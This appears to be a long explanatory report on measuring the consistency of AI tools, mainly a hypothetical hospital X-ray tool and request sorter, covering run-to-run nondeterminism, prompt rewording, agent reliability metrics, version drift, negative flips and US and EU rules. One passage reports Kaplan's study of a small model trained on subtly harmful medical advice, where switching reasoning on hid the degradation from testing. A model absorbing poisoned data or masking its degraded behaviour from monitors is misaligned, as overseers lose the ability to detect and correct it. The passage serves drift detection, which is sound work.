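Suppose repeated scores for the same patient have a standard deviation of 3 points. In the emergency department, where scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 20, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 400/409, or 0.98. In the screening clinic, where patients are more alike and that standard deviation is 4, the ICC is 16/25, or 0.64. The tool is equally noisy in both places, but the ICC measures how well the scores distinguish patients despite the noise, which is harder when patients are similar.

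Limits of agreement describe the noise in the units of the score. They are the average difference between paired results, plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of those differences. With the same 3-point noise, the limits are about −8 and 8. If one scanner also produced scores 5 points higher on average, the limits would be about −3 and 13. That constant difference would not change an ordinary correlation coefficient or some versions of the ICC.

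Whether an 8-point change matters depends on the threshold. If the tool marks films that score 60 or more, a change from 20 to 28 has no effect, while a change from 56 to 64 moves the patient up the queue. A hospital that turns scores into categories should measure agreement on both the scores and the categories.

### Why a language model varies at temperature zero

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks one. At temperature 1, it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

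One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits:

(1,230 + 4) + 4 = 1,230, but 1,230 + (4 + 4) = 1,240

A computer can round off small amounts as it adds, so the same numbers can give different totals when added in different orders. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates this with eight floating-point numbers, which gave 102 different totals.

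Thinking Machines Lab argues that, for language models, the order of the additions changes from run to run mainly because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together and divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The lab disputes the common theory that the order changes because graphics processors do many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish. When it ran the same large multiplication a thousand times on one processor, the results were identical every time.

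These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. The model then builds the rest of its answer on that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models under 12 combinations of hardware and software settings. Changing the batch size, or the number or type of processors, could change the responses significantly. Reasoning models were the most affected, because an early rounding difference could lead to a different chain of reasoning and sometimes a different final answer.

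This affects when a study should send its repeated requests. If the hospital sends them all one after another on a quiet night, the server load may hardly change, and the request sorter will look more repeatable than it is at eleven in the morning.

Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem, because a seed controls the random choice of tokens but not the numerical differences (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Engineers can rewrite the software so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, or use more precise numbers, which *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites as making results more stable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) considers identical outputs a solvable engineering problem, but the rewritten software processes fewer requests per second. The paper also describes an alternative, LLM-42, which checks and corrects only the answers that need to be repeatable,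 so mainly those answers require extra processing. Customers of a commercial service usually cannot make any of these changes and have to ask the supplier.

### New wording and reordered options

A server that gives identical answers to identical text could still give a different answer when a doctor writes "short of breath after a fall" instead of "fell, now breathless". This is the more serious problem for a hospital, because doctors rarely write two requests in the same words.

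To measure consistency, staff can write several versions of each request and have a radiologist confirm that they mean the same thing, because a small change in wording can alter the medical meaning. For example, "no longer breathless" implies that the patient was breathless earlier, while "not breathless" does not.

The order of the options can also affect the answer, since a model may be biased towards whichever comes first. The request sorter's four options can appear in 24 orders, but four rotations are enough to test each option once in each position. If the model chooses "infection" much more often when it comes first, the hospital can run each request in several orders and take the most common answer. Saeed and colleagues' SHIFT-JEV similarly treats a decision that changes with the order as a sign of risk.

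Staff should compare the individual answers as well as the accuracy because, as with the darkened films, changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

### Advice in a simulated crisis

Free-text answers are harder to compare because two responses can give the same advice in different words. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tried to measure differences in meaning. They gave five models a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked them to advise the US president. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

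In each simulation, the researchers collected 20 responses to the same prompt at temperature 1, then compared all 190 pairs. They used BERTScore, which converts words into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning in context and measures how closely two texts match. They subtracted the result from 1 to get an inconsistency score, which is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones.

To learn what the scores meant, they altered a set of other answers in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and rearranging sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping similar words gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as evidence of some difference in meaning.

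All five models exceeded that level. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most. Responses varied less when the prompt described a specific incident in which a US ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties, probably because there were fewer sensible ways to respond. Replacing the countries' names with colours made little difference for most models.

The score does not show whether two responses would lead to opposite decisions or differ only in emphasis. In one pair of GPT-4 responses that scored 0.73, both recommended going to the United Nations and strengthening the same naval task force. But one recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs, while the other recommended letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese maritime militia. A president's staff would need to know about that difference.

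The researchers also reworded the prompt in 20 equivalent ways and ran four of the models at temperature zero. The responses still differed in meaning about as much as repeated runs of an unchanged prompt at temperature 0.2, except GPT-4's, which differed less. For most models, only larger changes to the prompt, such as a different crisis or a different role for the model, can cause more inconsistency than temperature, although the paper's abstract says that rewording can. Those larger changes might justify different advice, so they are a weaker test of consistency.

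Shrivastava and colleagues used only one main scenario, and four of their five models came from OpenAI. Newer models have replaced all five, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful, and later research suggests that models are still sensitive to wording.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

The most thorough recent study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), tested AI agents, which use a language model and tools such as a web browser or database to carry out multi-step tasks. It covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

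The researchers tested agents on 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks after earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

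The study measures outcome consistency, which is how reliably an agent either succeeds or fails at the same task. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task and T is the number of tasks, then:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all runs fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Suppose the request sorter processes three requests five times each:

| Request | Right answers | p | (2p − 1)² | Pairs of runs that are both right |
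|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 6 of 10 |
| C | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 3 of 10 |
| Average | | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

Mean accuracy is 0.80, but outcome consistency is only 0.47. The last column gives a third measure, pass^k, the chance that k runs on the same case all succeed. It is 0.63 for two runs and 0.33 for all five, because the system got only request A right in every run. Pass^k falls when a system is inaccurate or inconsistent, so it suits a buyer who needs the right answer every time. Outcome consistency measures inconsistency separately from inaccuracy, but a system that is wrong in every run gets a perfect score.

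With few runs, the formula makes a system look more consistent than it is. Suppose the sorter is right on a request half the time, like a coin flip. Its true consistency is 0, but five runs cannot split evenly:

| Split of five runs | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 or 0–5 | 2/32 | 1.00 |
| 4–1 or 1–4 | 10/32 | 0.36 |
| 3–2 or 2–3 | 20/32 | 0.04 |

The average score is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2. With K runs, a coin flip scores 1/K on average, so results from studies with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable. A simple correction removes the bias:

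corrected C = (K × C − 1) / (K − 1)

For the three requests, this gives (5 × 0.467 − 1) / 4, or 0.33. The published version of the study corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint's consistency calculation, so a buyer should check which version a quoted score comes from.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and the newest models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order. The time and money they used also varied considerably, especially on GAIA.

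To measure robustness, the researchers compared accuracy under normal and altered conditions. Most models lost little accuracy when the software simulated faults such as timeouts or changed the format of dates and data fields. They differed much more in how well they handled reworded instructions, though the latest models had improved modestly. The measure is a ratio of accuracies, so it misses changes in individual answers that cancel out.

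The researchers also asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. But an agent can be well calibrated on average and still give nearly every answer the same confidence, which does not help a user decide which answers to check. Agents had generally become better at giving successes higher confidence than failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA.

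Reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The overall reliability score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability. That weighting is a matter of judgment, so a buyer has good reason to look at the separate results.

Two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents perform, and 26 airline tasks are a small sample. If the tasks' consistency scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the average would be 0.08, so a gap of 0.1 between two models could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, and another might give different results. They also point out that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy.

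Decision support differs from these tests because a person acts on the answer. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant, since a person can catch its errors. The distinction is reasonable, but a person who sees only one answer cannot tell whether a second run would have given a different one, so the hospital has to test for this.

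### What the standards require

NIST's AI risk framework asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, the international standard on AI terms includes consistency in its definition of reliability, and the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently. None of the three specifies how often a system must give the same answer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the NIST framework contains no metric or threshold for reliability. It also notes that ISO/IEC 42001, under which auditors can certify an organisation's management of AI, does not address how any particular agent behaves.

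The paper by Hsu and colleagues is a September 2026 working draft from a project sponsored by MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. It proposes a standard document for each agent a bank uses. The document would state how independently the agent works, its operational design domain, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. Software that only makes suggestions would be at the lowest of five levels of independence. If staff approve an agent's actions without really checking them, the bank would have to classify the agent at a higher level than its settings imply.

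The bank would run the same tasks repeatedly and report success, consistency across equivalent inputs and resistance to controlled changes as separate figures. It would set minimum results before testing, and missing any of them would block the document, regardless of the average. The proposal also distinguishes between claims a bank hasn't tested, claims it has tested itself and claims an independent assessor has tested.

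This would make claims about consistency easier to check, but the bank would still choose the minimum and could set it low enough for almost any agent to pass. US banking regulators offer little help, since their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk excludes generative AI and agents.

A hospital therefore has to set its own threshold based on the harm a changed answer could do. Suppose it decides that the image setting should change the result for no more than two of its 100 urgent films a day. By the 3/n rule, it would need to test about 150 urgent films and find no changed results to confirm this.

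### Is consistency worth measuring separately?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that current models are too far from perfect to make consistency tests unnecessary. They accept that a perfect model would not need them, since a model that is always right is also always consistent.

The formula shows how much force the objection has. If average accuracy is a, true outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)² and can be as high as 1:

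| Accuracy | Lowest possible consistency |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

A system that is 80% accurate might always fail on the same fifth of cases, which staff could learn to recognise, or it might fail at random on any case. Accuracy alone does not show which. At 99% accuracy, a consistency test can reveal little more, provided that the accuracy figure covers the wordings and conditions the system will meet. The objection is therefore strongest for narrow tasks on which a system is nearly perfect. It does not apply to questions with no agreed right answer, such as what a president should do in a crisis, because accuracy cannot be measured for them.

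The opposite objection is that variation can be useful. A radiologist listing possible explanations for an unusual shadow may benefit from several different answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and opposes deterministic inference in general, which its subtitle claims "kills".

Variation can also indicate uncertainty. Shrivastava and colleagues cite research in which inconsistent answers helped to identify hallucinations. The hospital could run each request five times and pass it to a person if the answers split three to two. It could also use the majority answer. If each run is right 80% of the time and the runs are independent, the majority answer from five runs is right 94% of the time. But if a difficult request lowers each run's accuracy to 40%, the majority answer is right only 32% of the time. Neither method catches an error that the model repeats in every run.

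Forcing a model to give identical answers would hide some of its uncertainty. A sorter that assigns "injury" only a slightly higher probability than "infection" would return "injury" every time, so it would look certain. This is a good reason to measure variation before suppressing it, but not to let chance decide what each patient gets. The hospital can run the model several times in the background, use the disagreement to decide which requests a person should review, and show staff one result.

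## Keeping answers consistent across months and model versions

A request sorter that gives the same answer in all five runs today may give a different one next March, even if the doctor's request is worded identically, because the system has changed in the meantime. The hospital may not know about the change, and repeated runs on one day cannot reveal it.

### Why answers change when the user has changed nothing

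| Cause | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Retraining | The supplier trains the X-ray tool on new films and releases another version |
| Silent update | The supplier alters the language model behind the request sorter but keeps its name |
| Retirement | The supplier withdraws the model, and the hospital has to move to its successor |
| New prompt | A programmer rewords the sorter's instructions to fix one kind of error |
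| Altered source document | An editor replaces the guideline that the software supplies to the model |

Suppliers usually announce when they will retire a model, so a hospital can plan for it, but they may also update a model without notice, and such an update produces no error message. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in companies, gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an update, it occasionally fails to do so, and staff identify the pattern only weeks later, after customer satisfaction has fallen.

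*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists ordinary reasons for such updates, including faster software, new hardware, protection against misuse and less precise versions of a model that cost less to run. Some changes are unauthorised. Three times in 2025, an altered system prompt (the standing instructions that a supplier places before each conversation) reached users of the Grok chatbot on X. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third.

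Updating the equipment that supplies the images can also change a system's answers. *The impact of updated imaging software* describes models that identify malignant breast lesions from ultrasound measurements of stiffness. The researchers tested them on 385 cases, using data from both the original and the updated software. With the updated software, one model's AUC rose from 0.872 to 0.934 and another's fell from 0.894 to 0.847, although nobody had changed either model.

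### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of version drift. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to four.

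*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticised the first version of the study, in which every number tested was prime. GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so the test made a change in guessing look like a collapse in ability. The study's programming test checked only whether the output ran exactly as written. The June version added ordinary text around its code, so its answers failed even if the code was correct. The critics concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the study contained no evidence of lost capability.

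The 84.0% comes from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites, which only partly answers the criticism. The researchers drew the composites at random, and about four in five composites in that range are easy to recognise because they are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The critics used composites with no factor below 30 and found all four models equally poor. The June version of GPT-4 labelled almost 99% of the numbers in the revised test composite, so its score was close to chance.

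A change in format can still cause errors. If the hospital's software is built to read the single word "injury" and the new model writes a full sentence, the software may reject a correct answer. A test should therefore record separately whether each answer was right and whether the software could read it.

Chen and colleagues compared two date-labelled model versions that OpenAI offered at the same time. The study shows how much an update can change a model's answers, but it does not show that a supplier changed a model without telling its customers.

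### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Chauvin and colleagues looked for undisclosed changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, which are addresses where a supplier offers a particular model. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the possible first tokens of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly from run to run, so they compared the averages for successive 24-hour periods.

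They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. None was on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. All but three of the changes involved open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A service that uses an open-weight model can still change if another company hosts the model and can alter how it runs. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests that users can reduce this risk by running an open model themselves and controlling its system prompt.

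No supplier confirmed a specific change. Two replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. The method also does not show whether the answers became better or worse, or whether the supplier had only moved the model to different hardware. It is useful mainly as a cheap way to detect that something has changed, and costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1's prices. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on one large marketplace returned the probabilities the method requires.

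Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. Two tests of "gpt-5-chat-latest", two months apart in 2025, gave opposite results on the balance of helpful and harmful behaviour. OpenAI can switch that name to a newer version at any time, but the earlier results came from another project, so differences in method may explain part of the reversal. A hospital should still choose a dated version wherever the supplier offers one.

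Medical studies have found smaller changes. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* tested GPT-4 on the same task in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025, and the model's sensitivity and specificity differed significantly between the dates. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* gave three chatbots the same 12 scenarios twice, about a year apart. Gemini changed seven answers, Copilot five and ChatGPT four. Some of the new answers followed medical guidelines more closely, and others less. With so few scenarios, ordinary run-to-run variation could explain some of the changes.

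An announced update can also cause problems. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of a commercial tuberculosis tool on chest X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City. The new version ranked the X-rays slightly better, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.76, but it also generally gave higher scores.

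| Version and cut-off | People with tuberculosis flagged (of 280) | People without it flagged (of 2,428) |
|---|---|---|
| Old, 0.217 | 253 | 1,315 |
| New, 0.217 | 270 | 1,868 |
| New, 0.480 | 253 | 1,380 |

A clinic that kept the old cut-off would have sent 570 more people for laboratory tests to find 17 more cases. With a new cut-off, the two versions showed no significant difference in accuracy. The better AUC came mostly from cut-offs too high for a screening programme to use.

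### Re-testing a fixed set of cases

A hospital can detect such changes by running the same cases through the system at regular intervals. Because the cases stay the same, a lasting change in the answers must come from the system. Input-shift alarms detect changes in the cases instead.

The set should include ordinary cases, borderline ones and rare ones where an error would be serious. Staff should send them through the whole system, including the prompt and the source documents, and save every answer along with:

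- the model version, date and supplier
- the prompt and the versions of any source documents
- the temperature, cut-offs and reasoning setting.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the reasoning setting can hide a change in a model. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers did not become measurably worse until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning switched off, they became steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan tested only two small models, but a hospital that sometimes shortens the reasoning to save money should test both settings.

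Kaplan also recommends calibrating the test. It should find no difference, apart from noise, between two samples of answers from an unchanged model. Deliberately changing the model by a known amount shows how small a change the test can detect. Anyone who later reports "no change" should also state how large a change the test could have missed.

The hospital can plot the results on a control chart, which shows when a result falls outside the system's normal variation. Suppose it runs 400 fixed requests through the sorter 20 times before relying on it, at different times of day. On average 12 answers differ from the reference answers, with a standard deviation of 2.5 between runs. A common alarm limit is three standard deviations above the average:

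12 + 3 × 2.5 = 19.5

A weekly run with 20 or more changed answers would then trigger an investigation. If the counts follow a normal distribution, this would happen by chance about once every 14 years. Eight results in a row above the average would also be suspicious, since the chance of that in any given eight runs is about 1 in 256.

The usual formula for counts gives a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.03 × 0.97), or 3.4, and a limit of about 22. This limit is too high here because the formula treats every request as equally likely to change, while in a fixed set the same few unstable requests cause most of the variation. The X-ray tool should give identical answers to identical files, so a single changed answer is enough reason to call the supplier.

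Staff should run the set on a schedule and before every planned change. If the hospital wants a new model and a new prompt, *AI Assurance* recommends testing each change separately before testing them together. This requires access to the old model, so the hospital has to finish testing before the supplier retires it.

Fixed test cases do not stay useful forever. A supplier that trains its model on customers' inputs may train it on the test cases too, which raises the score without making the model better at new cases. Staff can check for this by adding fresh cases of similar difficulty. If a new version gains eight points on the old cases but only one on the fresh ones, the old cases have probably leaked. Right answers can also go out of date, as when a guideline changes which collapsed lungs count as urgent. Staff then have to correct the reference answers, or a system that follows the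 new guideline will lose points.

When staff replace cases, they should run both the old and new ones on the same model version. Otherwise, a jump in the chart could come from either the new cases or a new model.

### One version change on 1,000 films

Suppose the supplier of the X-ray tool offers a new version, and the hospital runs both on 1,000 fixed films.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
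|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, but the new version gets 40 films wrong that the old one got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls these errors negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all films, here 4%.

McNemar's test can show whether the new version is really better. It ignores the 910 films on which both versions were right or both were wrong, because these do not favour either one. If the versions were equally accurate, each of the other 90 films would be as likely to flip one way as the other. With b films newly right and c newly wrong, the statistic is:

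(b − c)² / (b + c) = (50 − 40)² / 90 ≈ 1.1

This is below 3.84, the cutoff for significance at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 50 to 40 about three times in ten. The test therefore does not show an improvement, but it does not show that the versions are equally accurate either, because the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −0.9 to +2.9 percentage points. If the true gain were one point and films flipped at the same rate, the hospital would need about 7,000 films for an 80% chance of detecting it.

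The type of error matters too. Of the 100 urgent films in the set, the new version might get three newly right and eight newly wrong. Sensitivity would fall from 90% to 85%, the hospital's minimum, even though overall accuracy had risen. Because this drop is based on only 11 changed answers, the hospital should test more urgent films before it accepts the update.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found that individual scores changed even where the total barely did. They ran two versions of a breast-screening tool on 117,709 past examinations, including 200 that preceded interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds). The old version gave 90 of these 200 its highest risk score and the new one gave it to 89, but 23 cases had risen to that score and 24 had fallen from it. Among 737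 cancers found by screening, 58 rose to the highest score and 11 fell from it. McNemar's statistic, which compares the number of rises and falls, is about 32 for the cancers found by screening, a clear improvement, and 0.02 for the interval cancers.

Even retraining with a new random seed causes flips. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers retrained this way. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% in the worst cases for language models, and more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. *RAGFlip* (2026) applies the same before-and-after comparison to the software that finds source documents for a language model.

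Developers can reduce flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the cases that the old one got right. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate stayed near 30%. Averaging several models cut the negative flip rate to 1.7%, but needed about 16 times as many parameters.

### Users who had learned the old errors

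Radiologists who use the X-ray tool for a year learn where it goes wrong. They might find that it often flags pacemakers by mistake but is reliable on bedside films. If the new version handles pacemakers well but makes errors on bedside films, they will still doubt its correct answers about pacemakers and trust its wrong answers on bedside films.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this in an online game. Players decided whether each of 150 objects was defective. They could accept a recommendation from an AI that was right 80% of the time, or have the answer computed, which neither earned nor cost them anything. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents and a wrong one cost 16 cents, so players who always accepted would break even on average. To earn money, they had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such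 as blue squares.

Halfway through the experiment, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some players. They did better when the update introduced no new kinds of error. When it introduced new kinds, they did worse than players whose AI had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the AI's weaknesses again.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. For the X-ray tool, this is 860 out of 900, or 96%. In their experiments on predicting repeat offending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, models retrained on more data ranked cases better, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance.

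The game is weak evidence about radiologists, who have expertise and can see the film. Players also learned immediately whether each decision was right, while a doctor using a sepsis model may wait days, so relearning could take longer in a hospital. But the players' results stabilised again after the update, so a disruptive update may be worthwhile if the new model is much better, as Epic's second sepsis model was. Before switching, the hospital can show staff examples of the new errors, grouped by type of patient and film.

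### What US and EU rules require

The FDA lets manufacturers seek approval for some updates in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). According to the law firm Knobbe, a plan describes what the manufacturer will change and how it will assess the changes. Updates covered by the plan need no new marketing application, while some others still do (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A plan for the X-ray tool might cover retraining on films from new scanners if sensitivity stays above a stated limit. Reading children's films would be a new use and would probably need a new application.

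For each covered change, the manufacturer therefore has to measure whatever its own plan specifies. A plan could include a limit on negative flips, but a buyer should not assume it does. Knobbe also quotes the FDA as saying that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities.

The FDA calls for continuous monitoring of devices in use but does not set a method. Ketryx's *A Complete Guide to the FDA’s AI/ML Guidance for Medical Devices* lists separate FDA draft guidance from January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their life. The United States has no common figure for how consistent a device's answers must stay over time.

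In the EU, Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, this monitoring is meant to identify any need for corrective or preventive action and must be based on a written plan. The original Act required the European Commission to supply a template for that plan by February 2026. A 2025 proposal to amend the Act, described in a Council of the EU document, would have given providers more flexibility by removing the requirement for a harmonised plan.

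Like Article 15, Article 72 sets no figure for consistency. It also sets no interval between tests, so a provider could monitor continuously without ever rerunning a fixed set of cases. According to Digital Policy Alert, the monitoring duty began on 2 August 2026 for AI in products such as medical devices, two years before most other high-risk duties for those products. Providers should confirm that date in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

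A hospital that wants a definite standard has to put it in the contract. For the X-ray tool, the contract could require 60 days' notice of any change that might affect an answer, a version number with every result, and access to both versions during the notice period. It could also let the hospital refuse an update that misses more than an agreed number of the urgent films the old version caught.
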